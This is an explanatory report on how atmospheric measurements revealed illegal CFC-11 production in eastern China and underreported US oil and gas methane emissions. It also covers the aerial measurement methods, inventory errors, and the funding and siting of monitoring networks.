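Two groups of investigators had reached Chinese factories before the inversions appeared. One was the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a nonprofit that specializes in undercover work. After NOAA's researchers reported the global rise in May 2018, EIA staff contacted 25 foam manufacturers and suppliers through online business platforms. Of the 21 that answered, 18, spread over ten provinces, admitted to using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) describes this as common practice in the industry. Later that year EIA had foam samples from three Chinese companies tested, and all contained CFC-11.

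The companies' admissions and the laboratory results are strong evidence that foam makers were using CFC-11, but weaker evidence of how much they used. EIA did not pick the companies at random, so its result of 18 out of 21 can't be reliably extended to the whole industry. Its estimate of China's emissions, 10,000 to 12,000 tonnes a year, was close to the 13,000-tonne global rise, but its staff already knew the size of that rise when they made the estimate.

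New York Times reporters also investigated, visiting Xingfu, a town in Shandong with about 1,700 businesses making cooking and refrigeration equipment. Their story, republished by Pulse Kenya as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*, quotes a refrigerator manufacturer who had used CFC-11: "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent." While he was talking, four officials came in and ordered his factory to close.

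The Montreal Protocol seems to have created part of the motive. To meet the protocol's next deadlines, China was cutting supplies of HCFC-141b, the main legal foaming agent, and the price surged. The government was also requiring better building insulation, which increased demand for foam. A Shandong environment official wrote in 2017 that the price had driven some manufacturers back to black-market CFC-11, and a provincial office had described "quite vigorous" illegal production a year earlier. So some local officials knew about the problem before anyone published the atmospheric evidence.

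### China's response

The Chinese government acknowledged some illegal production but disputed its scale. In the second half of 2018 it inspected 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 at ten of them. In August officials seized 129.9 tonnes of the gas, about a week's worth of the extra emissions that Rigby and colleagues calculated for eastern China. *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used* (Hou, 2019) reported the response of a center within the environment ministry after those findings came out. The center argued, based on sales of legal foaming agents and the output of foam, that much illegal gas could not have been used.

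Less than 1% of the inspected companies had CFC-11, compared with 86% of those that answered EIA. The two groups probably differed, since EIA had looked for suppliers who might sell it. Some foam makers had also stopped using CFC-11 or closed by the time inspectors came. But companies told EIA they were warned before inspections, and staff at a plant in Hebei described hiding their materials. Inspections that companies know about in advance are weak evidence that the gas was rare.

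Chinese scientists also raised objections. Yao Bo of the China Meteorological Administration told Caixin that there were too few stations and that the estimate could be off by nearly half. He was roughly right about the uncertainty, since the estimated rise was 7 Gg a year, plus or minus 3 Gg, or 43%. But the true figure could also have been higher than the estimate, and even a rise of 4 Gg a year would have been far too much for a country that had ended production.

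Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, asked who could have been buying so much of the gas. Assuming that a tenth of the CFC-11 escapes, Caixin calculated that 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean 70,000 tonnes of use a year, more than China's production quota for HCFC-141b of just over 60,000 tonnes. The industry's higher estimates of total leakage, 20% to 55%, imply production of about 13,000 to 34,000 tonnes a year, which would still be a very large black market but a possible one. Caixin reports that a single company in Shandong made 1,102 tonnes between November 2011 and October 2012, so 12 to 31 plants of that size would have been enough. By 2015, Shandong had shut down 15 illegal makers of CFC-11 and a similar gas.

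The government disputed the figures but also tightened enforcement. By September 2019 it had trained 370 local officers in the law, inspection and the use of portable testing equipment, according to UNEP, the UN's environment program. Ten chemical producers set up a hotline and a reward fund for whistleblowers. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the committee that oversees the protocol's funding for developing countries welcomed the government's plans and suggested that China hire an outside consultant to study why the illegal trade had arisen.

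### The fall in emissions

Park's team found that eastern China accounted for much of the fall in global emissions between 2018 and 2019. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) sets the regional results beside the global ones, with slightly revised figures for the earlier years:

| Gg a year | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 56 ± 10 |
| 2014–2017 | 15 ± 4 | 70 ± 10 |
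| 2019 | 5 ± 1 | 52 ± 10 |

The region's emissions fell by 10 ± 3 Gg, which is more than three standard deviations from zero, so the drop is better established than the rise. Most of the drop came from Shandong and Hebei, where emissions had increased. It also makes the rise more credible, because a constant fault in the transport models could not have produced an increase and then a decrease in the same two provinces. The region accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline.

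The carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 results suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017–2018. The government had tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride in January 2018, four months before NOAA's researchers published the global rise. The publicity probably sped up a crackdown that had already started in some places, but the measurements cannot show how much of the decline was due to the publicity.

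Nobody has located the rest of the extra emissions. NOAA estimates that global emissions in 2019 were still 2 to 24 Gg above what they would have been without unreported production, partly because foam made with the illegal gas leaks for years. Stephen Montzka, who led the global analyses, told Science News, "I think we got lucky this time," referring to the monitoring stations that happened to be near the main source.

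### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2011–October 2012 | A company in Shandong illegally makes 1,102 tonnes of CFC-11. |
| 2013 | Global emissions begin to rise, and spikes at Gosan and Hateruma start to grow. |
| 2014 | Montzka notices odd CFC-11 readings in NOAA's flasks, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*. |
| 2014–2017 | Eastern China emits about twice as much CFC-11 a year as in 2008–2012. |
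| 2016–2017 | Environment officials in Shandong write about illegal production in the province. |
| 2017–2018 | Carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 results point to falling production in eastern China. |
| January 2018 | China tightens controls on carbon tetrachloride. |
| May 2018 | Montzka and colleagues publish the global rise. |
| June–July 2018 | The New York Times and EIA report that Chinese foam makers are using CFC-11. |
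| Second half of 2018 | Chinese officials inspect 1,172 companies and find CFC-11 at ten. |
| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace about half of the rise to eastern China, and the Chinese government disputes the scale. |
| 2019 | Emissions from eastern China average 5 Gg for the year, down from 15 in 2014–2017, and global emissions return to about their 2008–2012 level. |
| February 2021 | The teams led by Montzka and Park publish the decline. |

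## How did measurements from the air show that oil and gas methane was underreported?

The CFC-11 reports were wrong because someone was making a gas that no country had declared. Oil and gas companies do declare methane, most of which they release legally, so researchers had to show that the declared amounts were too small. Two large studies did this with measurements from aircraft. *US oil and gas system emissions* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) estimated that six US regions were losing an average of 2.95% of the gas they produced, roughly three times the government's figure. *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the country and found a smaller loss, 1.6%, but a total about five times the government's. Alvarez and colleagues had already found underreporting in 2018, when they combined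 a series of field studies, largely from ground measurements, and estimated national emissions about 60% above EPA's inventory.

### From sunlight to a methane column

MethaneAIR, the instrument that MacKay and colleagues used, is an imaging spectrometer, a camera that splits the light from each patch of ground into many narrow bands of wavelength. Sunlight travels down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels up to the aircraft. On the way, methane absorbs some of it at particular infrared wavelengths, so those bands look darker where there is more methane. The relationship is

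I = I₀e^(−σN).

I₀ is the light that would arrive without methane, I is the light that does arrive, N is the amount of methane along the path, and σ is how strongly methane absorbs at that wavelength, which laboratories have measured. Suppose the usual amount of methane absorbs half the light in one band, so that σN is 0.69. With 1% more methane, the light reaching the aircraft dims by only 0.7%.

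Dark soil dims the light too, but it also dims neighboring bands that methane does not absorb, so researchers can correct for it. Haze is harder to correct for because it changes the length of the light's path. In *Methane retrieval from MethaneAIR using the CO2 Proxy Approach*, Chan Miller, Roche and colleagues (2023) do this by also measuring carbon dioxide in the same light. Carbon dioxide varies little over a flight, and haze affects both measurements almost equally, so dividing the methane measurement by the carbon dioxide measurement cancels most of the error.

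The measurement for each patch of ground is a column, meaning all the methane in the air above it. A square meter of ground has about 10 tonnes of air above it, containing roughly 11 grams of methane. A leak might add a tenth of a gram to that amount.

### From a column to an emission rate

A column shows how much methane is in the air at one moment. To find how fast it is escaping, researchers also need the wind speed. Suppose a plume is 500 meters wide, contains an extra 0.1 grams of methane per square meter and drifts at 5 meters a second. The methane crossing a line drawn through the plume each second is

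0.1 × 500 × 5 = 250 grams,

or 900 kilograms an hour. If emissions are steady, the source must be releasing methane at the same rate. Any error in the wind speed carries straight through to the answer, so a wind of 6 meters a second would make it 1,080 kilograms. MacKay and colleagues allow for wind errors of 20% in either direction.

Real plumes are irregular in shape, so the MethaneAIR team divides the scene into squares of 600 by 600 meters and calculates how much more methane leaves each square than enters it. A large net outflow suggests a source. The team then outlines the plume and takes its upwind end as the origin. *Methane Point Source Quantification Using MethaneAIR* (Chulakadabba, Sargent and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the method on controlled releases, in which a ground crew releases a known amount of gas.

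This method works for sources that emit more than about 200 kilograms an hour. The invented gas site, at 14 kilograms an hour, would produce no plume it could detect. To include such sources, the researchers run an inversion, as the CFC-11 teams did, but on a map of methane columns instead of readings from two stations. The inversion assigns emissions to squares about one kilometer across. It favors smooth maps, allows no negative emissions and must account for all the extra methane that the aircraft measured, instead of starting from a guess about each source.

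### What the two studies measured

Sherwin and colleagues combined 15 aerial campaigns over regions with 52% of US onshore oil production and 29% of gas production. The campaigns produced 986,238 measurements, according to the public radio station Classical WMHT (2024). The aircraft could not detect small leaks, so the researchers simulated those using other measurements and added them. Losses ranged from 0.75% of gas production in a region with very productive gas wells to 9.63% in a fast-growing oil region. A co-author told Axios that the surveyed operations emitted more than 6 million tons of methane a year (*Methane emissions are triple government estimates*, 2024). The team has since released *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*, but the percentages here are from the original paper.

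MacKay and colleagues analyzed 32 flights over 12 basins (areas of oil- and gas-bearing rock) between June and October 2023. The jet flew at about 12 kilometers and covered roughly 10,000 square kilometers in two hours. The measured areas accounted for 70% of onshore production in the 48 contiguous states. If emissions were constant all year, these areas emitted 8.9 million tonnes of methane, including 7.9 million from oil and gas. EPA's inventory gives 1.6 million for oil and gas in the same areas.

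The table shows MacKay and colleagues' measurements for seven of the basins, with 95% uncertainty ranges. The loss rate is methane emitted as a share of methane produced.

| Basin | Flights | Measured, tonnes an hour | EPA, tonnes an hour | Ratio | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permian (Texas, New Mexico) | 8 | 314 ± 107 | 49 | 6.4 | 2.4% |
| Appalachian (Pennsylvania and neighbors) | 3 | 160 ± 75 | 22 | 7.4 | 0.9% |
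| Haynesville-Bossier (Louisiana, Texas) | 3 | 95 ± 27 | 25 | 3.9 | 0.9% |
| Greater Green River (mainly Wyoming) | 2 | 42 ± 11 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 5.2% |
| Uinta (mainly Utah) | 2 | 35 ± 17 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 7.7% |
| Denver-Julesburg (mainly Colorado) | 5 | 24 ± 10 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.3% |
| Barnett (Texas) | 1 | 22 ± 13 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.6% |
| All 12 basins | 32 | 898 ± 144 | 182 | 4.9 | 1.6% |

The overall figure fails the discrepancy test by a wide margin. The measured total of 7.9 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 million, is 6.3 million higher than the inventory's 1.6 million. To pass at k = 2, the inventory would need a standard deviation of about 3.1 million tonnes, nearly twice its own total. The results for single basins are less clear. The gap is more than two standard deviations of the measurement in ten of the 12 basins, but not in the Barnett or North Dakota's Bakken, each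 of which had only one flight. EPA's figures are for 2020 and the flights were in 2023, but MacKay and colleagues think it unlikely that emissions changed enough in that time to explain such large differences.

### Why did a lower loss rate give a larger multiple?

Sherwin and colleagues found that a larger share of the gas was escaping than MacKay and colleagues did, but MacKay and colleagues reported a larger error in the inventory. This is partly because the two teams flew over different areas. Gas is often a by-product in oil fields, so even moderate leaks are a large share of the small amount produced. Sherwin and colleagues covered over half of the country's onshore oil production but less than a third of its gas production. About half of the gas from MacKay and colleagues' 12 basins comes from the Appalachian and Haynesville-Bossier basins, which lose only 0.9% of their gas.

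MacKay and colleagues found a lower loss rate but a larger multiple of the official figure because the two teams used different official figures. Sherwin and colleagues divided their 2.95% by a national EPA rate of 1.01%, which gives 2.9. MacKay and colleagues used EPA's inventory for exactly the areas they had flown over, which implies a loss rate of only 0.4%. Their 1.6% is 4 times that rate, and their estimate in tonnes is 4.9 times the inventory's. These two ratios differ partly because of rounding, and probably also because the basins produced less gas in 2020. Compared with the national 1.01%, MacKay and colleagues' loss rate would have been only 1.6 times as high.

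The same rate of leakage can look normal by the national standard and very high by the local one, as estimates for Pennsylvania and the Appalachian basin show. Sherwin said that his team's estimates in Pennsylvania and Colorado were on par with EPA's or lower, according to Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher*. MacKay and colleagues put Appalachian emissions at more than seven times EPA's figure. But the measured loss rates were close, at less than 1% in Pennsylvania and 0.9% for the Appalachian basin. The Appalachian emissions look so high against EPA's figure because its inventory implies a loss of only about 0.1% in the areas that the jet covered.

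EPA places only 21% of the country's onshore oil and gas methane in areas with 70% of production. It assigns the remaining 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the country, where the implied loss rate is 3.6%. Some of that is reasonable, since pipelines and city gas networks leak far from the wells. But MacKay and colleagues suggest that EPA may also be applying average emission factors in basins where those averages don't fit. If every well gets a similar factor, a region with many small old wells will appear to emit a lot, and a region with fewer, highly productive wells will appear cleaner than it is.

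The "five times" figure therefore does not apply to the whole country. EPA's onshore total is 7.7 million tonnes. If EPA is right about the areas not surveyed from the air, the true total is 7.9 + 6.1 = 14 million tonnes, or 1.8 times the official figure. If those areas instead lose 1.6% of their gas, like the measured ones, they emit about 2.7 million tonnes, and the national total is 1.4 times the official figure. Alvarez and colleagues' 60% excess is within that range. The inventory therefore seems to have understated national emissions by a factor of less than two, and to have been much less accurate about where the methane came from.

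### Why did the inventories come out too low?

A few sites emit most of the methane. In 11 of Sherwin and colleagues' 15 surveys, between 0.05% and 1.66% of well sites caused 50–79% of all well-site emissions. Emissions were similarly concentrated among pipelines and other facilities between the wells and the customers. These facilities contributed 18–57% of regional totals. Researchers call the largest sources "super-emitters", often meaning those that emit more than 100 kilograms an hour.

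An average emission factor can be far off when a few sites emit most of the methane. A hypothetical field has 1,000 sites, of which 990 emit 1 kilogram an hour and ten emit 150. The total is 2,490 kilograms an hour, and 1% of the sites cause 60% of it. An agency sets its emission factor by averaging 50 randomly chosen sites. The sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten high emitters. If it does, the factor is 1 kilogram an hour per site and the inventory comes to 1,000 kilograms an hour, or 40% of the true total. If the sample includes exactly one high emitter, the factor is about 4 kilograms and the inventory is about 60% too high.

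In *Sampling variability under extreme skewness*, Daniels and Hammerling (2026) used realistic data, drawing repeated samples from Sherwin and colleagues' distribution for the Denver-Julesburg basin. When they sampled 200 of its 7,000 measurements, the average was too low 72% of the time, and 95% of the errors fell between −40% and +210%. Even when they sampled half of the measurements, the 95% range still included errors of 15% in either direction. In four of the six basins in the study, a campaign would have to measure over 80% of the sites to be reasonably sure of getting within 10% of the true average.

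Small samples explain only part of the problem. Daniels and Hammerling point out that the average of a random sample is unbiased, because occasional large overestimates balance the many small underestimates. If sampling error were the only cause, some countries or industries would have inventories that were far too high. Two other practices probably lower the official figures. First, an agency may set a factor from a single small study and use it for decades, as EPA did with its 1996 factors for pneumatic controllers. Any error then persists, and it is most likely an underestimate. Second, the rules left out many abnormal releases, including the large events that EPA added to subpart W only in 2024. Gabrielle Pétron, an atmospheric scientist who was not involved in Sherwin's study, told the Associated Press (2024) that "most 'official' accounting" ignores super-emitters.

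Researchers still disagree about how much of the methane comes from the largest sources. Daniels and Hammerling compared Sherwin and colleagues' emissions distributions with those of Williams and colleagues. In five of the six basins, sources below 100 kilograms an hour contributed more in Williams's version. Controlling roughly 1% of sites would get the country "halfway there", Sherwin said in the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks* (2024), a version of the Associated Press story. If smaller leaks contribute more than he thinks, controlling those sites would achieve less. Under either version, an emission factor based on a few typical sites would still be too low.

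### Was anyone's report false?

The measurements showed that EPA's inventory, which is a national estimate and not any one company's report, was too low. The inventory draws partly on industry data, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Data Show U.S. Oil & Gas Methane Emissions* (2024), a press release from the nonprofit behind the MethaneAIR flights. But a company that counted its equipment correctly and multiplied by EPA's factors had followed the rules, even if it emitted five times the amount it calculated. The reports understated actual emissions mostly because of omissions and wrong factors rather than concealment.

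Canada's experience supports this reading. Its government has started to use atmospheric measurements in the official inventory, and MacKay and colleagues say that this change of method significantly reduced the gap between measured and reported oil and gas emissions. It did not require anyone to expose cheating.

Still, an honest mistake is harder to excuse the longer it goes uncorrected, and researchers were publishing similar discrepancies by 2014. Rob Jackson, a Stanford University climate scientist who did not work on the study, told the Associated Press that the industry emits far more "than they or government agencies admit" and that nothing had changed after more than a decade of evidence. "Admit" implies that companies knew. Evidence of what they knew comes from documents, such as the lobbying records that EPA released, and not from aerial measurements.

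### A trace that lasts for hours

Unexplained CFC-11 was suspicious wherever it turned up, because the gas has no natural source and almost no legal new production. Methane comes from wetlands, cattle, landfills and coal mines as well as from oil and gas. It stays in the atmosphere for 9 to 11 years, but once a leak has mixed into the surrounding air, it is a tiny addition to a large and varying background, and nobody can tell which site it came from. Observers therefore need to measure the plume before it disperses. In a wind of 5 meters a second, a plume crosses 100 kilometers, roughly the width of the area that MethaneAIR covers in a flight, in under six hours.

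Extra CFC-11 stays in the air for years, so NOAA could have closed its stations for four years and still found it afterward. But if a tank hatch sticks open on Monday and a worker closes it on Tuesday, an aircraft that arrives on Thursday will miss that leak. If a site leaks 10% of the time, at random, one flight has a 10% chance of catching it leaking and eight flights have a 57% chance. It would take 22 flights to reach 90%.

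Estimating a region's total emissions takes fewer flights than estimating one site's, because researchers can measure many sites instead of measuring one site many times. If each of 1,000 sites has a large leak 1% of the time, a single flight over all of them will find about ten leaking. The next flight will find a different ten, but the total will be similar. This assumes that the average across many sites at one time matches the average for one site over a long period. Daniels and Hammerling say that, to their knowledge, no study has yet tested this assumption.

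Some leaks last long enough for an aircraft to detect them on a later flight. In April and May 2024, the nonprofit Carbon Mapper surveyed New Mexico's part of the Permian for 18 days. It found more than 500 super-emitting sources and observed 300 of them repeatedly over multiple days, according to *Duration of super-emitting oil and gas methane sources* (2026).

### Do short daytime flights represent a year?

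MacKay and colleagues acknowledge that a two-hour daytime flight may miss variation over a day, a week or a season. The five flights over the Delaware part of the Permian gave totals of 136, 73, 41, 44 and 129 tonnes an hour. The flights did not all cover the same area, but a company or an agency could fairly object to an annual figure based on only one.

One flight over the northeastern Appalachian basin may have inflated the estimate. It measured a plume of 69.9 tonnes an hour, the largest of the campaign, which the researchers think was short-lived. No other flight covered that area, so there were no other measurements to average it with. The arithmetic of the published totals shows that the oil and gas figure includes the plume. Treated as if it lasted all year, it adds about 0.6 million tonnes, or 8% of the result for all 12 basins. Without it, the Appalachian ratio would fall from 7.4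 to about 4.2, but the overall ratio would fall only from 4.9 to 4.5.

Flying only by day could consistently overestimate emissions, because crews do much of their maintenance during working hours and some of it involves venting gas. Sherwin also had no nighttime measurements and said emissions could be lower then, according to EnergyCapital HTX. The season probably makes MacKay and colleagues' result too low. *Seasonality and Declining Intensity of Methane Emissions* used weekly satellite observations of the Permian and found that emissions were about 50% higher in winter than in summer, a pattern that also appeared in measurements from towers and aircraft. Flights between June and October would have missed the months with the highest emissions.

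The main reply to the objection is that methane estimates from other methods, with different weaknesses, are also far above the inventory. In the satellite study, the Permian's oil and gas emissions were estimated at 4.0 ± 1.1 million tonnes a year for 2019–2023. MacKay and colleagues' figure of 314 tonnes an hour, or 2.75 million tonnes a year, covers areas with 88% of the basin's production, and scales up to 3.1 million for the whole basin. If emissions are 50% higher in the winter half of the year than in the summer half, the annual figure becomes 3.9 million. The two estimates are this close partly by luck, given the errors in both, but a satellite that passes over all year avoids the problem of relying on a few summer flights.

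Estimates for single flights agree less closely. MacKay and colleagues compared each of 32 flights with a range based on earlier studies and describe the agreement as generally good, with only four more than a factor of two outside the range. By a stricter standard, the flight's margin of error overlaps the earlier range for 19 of the 32, and most of the other estimates are above it. The methods can also disagree about whole regions. The satellite study estimated that New Mexico's part of the Permian lost 4.5% of its gas in 2019 and 2.1% in 2023, whereas Sherwin and colleagues' highest figure, also from New Mexico, was 9.63%. Differences in dates and boundaries may explain some of this. The disagreements leave real doubt about individual basins and years, but they are mostly between estimates that are all well above the inventory.

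### Whose methane is it?

An aircraft measures methane from all sources, so researchers have to separate out the oil and gas share. MacKay and colleagues took published estimates for farms, landfills, coal mines and other sources in each area, added any large plumes they had traced to such sources, and subtracted the sum from the measured total. The subtraction hardly affects the result for the Permian, where oil and gas account for about 99% of the methane. In the Denver-Julesburg basin, which has many cattle and landfills, they subtracted 13 of 37 tonnes an hour. If the other sources there emit 50% more than the published estimates, the oil and gas figure falls from 24 tonnes an hour to about 18, or from 3.0 to 2.2 times EPA's figure.

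That worry is realistic because some of the published estimates are themselves bottom-up, and recent measurements suggest that inventories understate landfill emissions too. As a check, the researchers also divided the methane using maps of where each kind of source is located. This gave 841 tonnes an hour for the 12 basins instead of 898, a 6% difference, although the method relies on some of the same inventories.

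Researchers can trace a methane plume above about 200 kilograms an hour to its origin, match the location to a well pad or compressor station, and look up the owner. They cannot do this for the many smaller leaks that appear only as a raised average over a square kilometer, which may contain equipment from several companies. A regional total can therefore show that the companies in a basin together emitted more than the inventory estimates, but not how much of the excess each one emitted. Sherwin and colleagues' measurements were also anonymized, so readers could not compare them with any named company's report.

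## Who ran and paid for the measurements?

Governments paid for most of the CFC-11 measurements, but the main networks weren't set up to police the Montreal Protocol. The two global networks began in 1977 and 1978, about a decade before the treaty, and their founders were interested in how air moves and how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. The methane surveys had more varied funders, including the fossil fuel industry and an environmental group.

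### The networks and their funders

NOAA scientists first measured CFC-11 in 1973, because a gas that comes only from factories is convenient for tracing how air and seawater mix. In 1977 they began regularly collecting air in flasks at five remote sites: Barrow in Alaska, Niwot Ridge in Colorado, Mauna Loa, American Samoa and the South Pole. By 2015 they had 16 sites, according to NOAA's *HATS Flask Sampling Program*. The US government funds the work, and anyone can download the results.

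The second network is the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which began in 1978 under another name. Its founders wanted to know whether CFCs last long enough to reach the ozone layer. According to MIT's *Monitoring the atmosphere, changing the world* (2018), the chemical industry supported the project at first because it wanted to be well placed to invent replacements if governments banned CFCs. Within three years, the scientists found that most ozone-depleting gases end up in the stratosphere. NASA later became the main funder.

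Kyungpook National University in South Korea runs the Gosan station, and Japan's National Institute for Environmental Studies (NIES) runs the Hateruma station. These two stations traced the gas to eastern China, and neither was part of the original network. *History of chemically and radiatively important atmospheric gases* (Prinn, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) describes how AGAGE and its partner stations were funded in 2018 and who could use their data. The table adds NOAA for comparison.

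| | Measuring since | Main funder | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA flasks | 1977 | US government | Public |
| AGAGE's core stations | 1978 | NASA, with British, Australian and other agencies | Public, usually after 12–18 months |
| Hateruma | 2004 | Japan's environment ministry and NIES | On request |
| Gosan | 2007 | South Korea's education ministry, through a basic research program | Monthly averages public |
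| Shangdianzi, near Beijing | 2010, with a gap | China Meteorological Administration | On request |

Data from the two stations that mattered most for locating the source were therefore less open than data from AGAGE's core stations. A monthly average can show that polluted air reached Gosan, but not on which days or from which direction, and the inversions depend on those details. Anyone repeating the calculation in 2018 would have had to ask the Korean and Japanese scientists for the detailed readings.

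### Could a faulty instrument have caused the slowdown?

These instruments measure CFC-11 by comparing each air sample with a tank of reference gas with a known CFC-11 content. If the tank slowly loses CFC-11 and the laboratory keeps using the original value, every air sample will seem to contain more CFC-11 than it does. A loss of 0.43% a year would add 1 ppt a year to readings near 230 ppt. That is about the size of the slowdown NOAA reported, so loss from the tank was one of the first things to rule out.

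AGAGE guards against this with many tanks. Staff at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California make the primary standards by weighing tiny amounts of pure gas into artificial air that contains none of it. They also keep a set of tanks of real air, add at least one each year, and compare the tanks with one another and with the primary standards, so a tank that drifts will stand out. Scripps staff calibrate the tanks that go to the stations before and after use.

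NOAA prepares its own standards. Prinn and colleagues oppose the single central scale for each gas that some researchers would prefer, because two independent scales make it easier to notice an error in either one. NIES also makes its own standards for Hateruma, so even the two stations near China did not depend on the same reference gas.

The two global networks measure air at several of the same sites, so their readings can be compared directly. Between 1993 and 2017, NOAA's CFC-11 readings averaged 0.9993 times AGAGE's, a difference of less than 0.2 ppt. But the match was closer at some times than at others, and Prinn and colleagues describe the two records as consistent to about 1% over time. That is 2.3 ppt, which is more than the slowdown's effect over two years. Agreement between the networks in a single year would therefore have been weak evidence. Their agreement on the change in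 the rate of decline over several years was more convincing.

In the late 1990s, NOAA's readings of carbon tetrachloride were 3.5–4% higher than AGAGE's, but by 2013–2017 the difference had shrunk to about 1.5%. At least one of the records must have drifted, and nobody would have known if only one network had measured the gas.

NOAA's own instruments also overlapped. Replacing an instrument can create a false jump in a long record, and NOAA had to replace a mass spectrometer in 2009 because it was wearing out after 18 years. But the start and end dates in NOAA's *Chlorofluorocarbon-11 (CCl3F)* show that three systems measured CFC-11 continuously from 2010 to 2019. No CFC-11 system entered or left service around 2013, when emissions began to rise. NOAA retired one of the three in 2019, the year emissions fell, but kept the other two running.

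AGAGE scientists had also noticed the problem before NOAA's team published it. *Eastern China pinpointed as source of rogue ozone-depleting emissions* (Krummel, Dunse and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used AGAGE data to advise their government that CFC-11 emissions had risen significantly since 2011. This makes the agreement between the networks more persuasive, because AGAGE's scientists weren't just looking for a result they had read about.

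All of this needed a long record. A network that opened in 2013 would have measured a fall of roughly 1 ppt a year but would have had no earlier rate of its own to compare it with. Its scientists would have had to rely on models of how fast old foam leaks, and those are much easier to dispute. Gosan opened only six years before the rise, just early enough to provide the 2008–2012 baseline for eastern China.

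Researchers can also recheck old measurements. AGAGE keeps its raw instrument data, so its staff can recalculate the whole record when the calibration improves. CSIRO has stored tanks of clean air from Cape Grim, in Tasmania, since the mid-1970s, and researchers have measured gases in that air that no instrument could detect when it was collected.

### Why did the location of the stations matter?

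AGAGE's founders put their first stations far from industry. Ronald Prinn, who leads the network, said in an announcement from MIT and the University of Bristol that they wanted air representative of the whole atmosphere. Later stations are closer to industrial regions, which makes sources easier to find. According to Krummel and colleagues, Gosan is about 1,000 km and Hateruma about 2,000 km from the suspected center of the emissions, while Mauna Loa is more than 8,000 km away.

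AGAGE's stations also measure much more often, about every two hours. If a plume takes a day to pass, a station records it about a dozen times, but a weekly NOAA flask has at most a one in seven chance of catching it.

An emissions estimate can depend heavily on where the station is, because even a good station can miss a source if the wind rarely blows from that direction. In 2003, Krol and colleagues claimed that Europe had been emitting large amounts of methyl chloroform, a banned solvent, without reporting it. AGAGE scientists then estimated Europe's emissions for 2000–2003 from two of their own stations. Measurements at Mace Head, on Ireland's west coast, gave 0.3 Gg a year, while those at Jungfraujoch, in the Swiss Alps, gave 3.4 Gg. Both figures were well below the earlier claim but above what Europe's reported consumption implied.

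Gosan and Hateruma are downwind of eastern China but outside the country, so the Chinese government could not refuse the scientists entry, delay their visit or warn a factory that they were coming. Foam makers had told EIA's investigators that they got such warnings before official inspections.

There were stations inside China too. Shangdianzi is closer to Hebei than Gosan is, and NOAA had a flask site at Mount Waliguan, far to the west of the suspected factories. Rigby and colleagues' four inversions used neither. If they had depended on Shangdianzi, a Chinese government agency would have controlled the funding, the instrument and the data. There is no sign that the agency would have withheld anything, and some of its scientists co-wrote AGAGE's history. One of them, Yao Bo, was the contact for Shangdianzi's data and later told Caixin that the estimate for eastern China was very uncertain.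 But a result that could embarrass a government is more credible if that government could not have blocked it.

Gosan and Hateruma also measure air from South Korea and Japan, whose governments paid for the stations, so they are not outside observers of those two countries. The finding that emissions had not increased in either country would look weaker if Korean and Japanese scientists had produced it alone, but groups in Britain, Switzerland and the United States ran the computer simulations.

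### What did the missing stations cost?

The missing stations left researchers unsure whether there was a second large source. Subtracting eastern China's rise of 7 ± 3 Gg a year from the global rise of 13 ± 5 leaves 6 ± 6, so the remainder could be close to zero or as large as the Chinese source. Settling this would require measuring polluted air from the unmonitored regions, not more analysis of the global average.

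Those regions cover most of the world. Sunyoung Park, who runs Gosan, said the Korean and Japanese stations can detect emissions only from eastern China, the Korean peninsula and western Japan. The rest of AGAGE covers parts of North America, Europe and southern Australia.

The treaty's parties have since agreed that this is a problem. Ray Weiss, one of AGAGE's principal investigators, said in the University of Bristol's *Research shows emissions of banned ozone-depleting substance are back on the decline* (2021) that they were expanding measurements "in key regions of the globe" as a direct result of the CFC-11 findings. He did not say where the new stations would be or who would pay for them. The two newer sites in Zhejiang are on Chinese territory and do not cover India, Russia or South America.

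A station can be added without a treaty. AGAGE's station on Mount Mugogo, in Rwanda, opened in 2015 with instruments paid for by MIT alumni, and Rwanda's education ministry covers the infrastructure and operations. Flask sites are another option, and NOAA found that using glass flasks instead of steel ones made new sites much cheaper to start. But weekly flask samples are better for tracking the global average than for locating a source, so cheap sites would fill only part of the gap.

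### Does the money have to be independent?

Weiss told MIT that monitoring emissions is "not exciting, but it has to be done independently." Two of the projects behind the findings on CFCs and methane nevertheless took money from the industry under scrutiny.

The chemical industry supported AGAGE early on, but the scientists still found that CFCs reach the stratosphere, which strengthened the case for banning them. More recently, the Stanford Natural Gas Initiative, which the fossil fuel industry supports, funded Sherwin and colleagues' methane study, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. The researchers still found about three times as much methane as the government had estimated. Sherwin said the true figure was probably higher because the team had made conservative assumptions.

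These examples show that industry funding does not always prevent an unwelcome result, but they do not show that it is harmless. If a funder had stopped a study or kept its results private, the public might never have heard of it, so the published studies are a biased sample. The companies also had some reason to want to find the leaks, because the escaped gas was worth about $1 billion a year to them. However, the damage to the climate and air quality was $9.3 billion a year, and it fell mostly on other people.

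Funding can also influence a study's methods without changing its main conclusion. Ritesh Gautam, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, told Eos that methods like Sherwin's may underestimate emissions from small sources, though nothing suggests that the funding caused this. Gautam isn't a neutral critic either, since his employer campaigns for methane cuts and was behind the MethaneAIR flights, and he co-authored MacKay and colleagues' study. One study had support from industry and the other from an environmental group, and both found that the official inventory was far too low. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either study alone, and probably stronger than a single study paid for by a funder with no stake in the answer.

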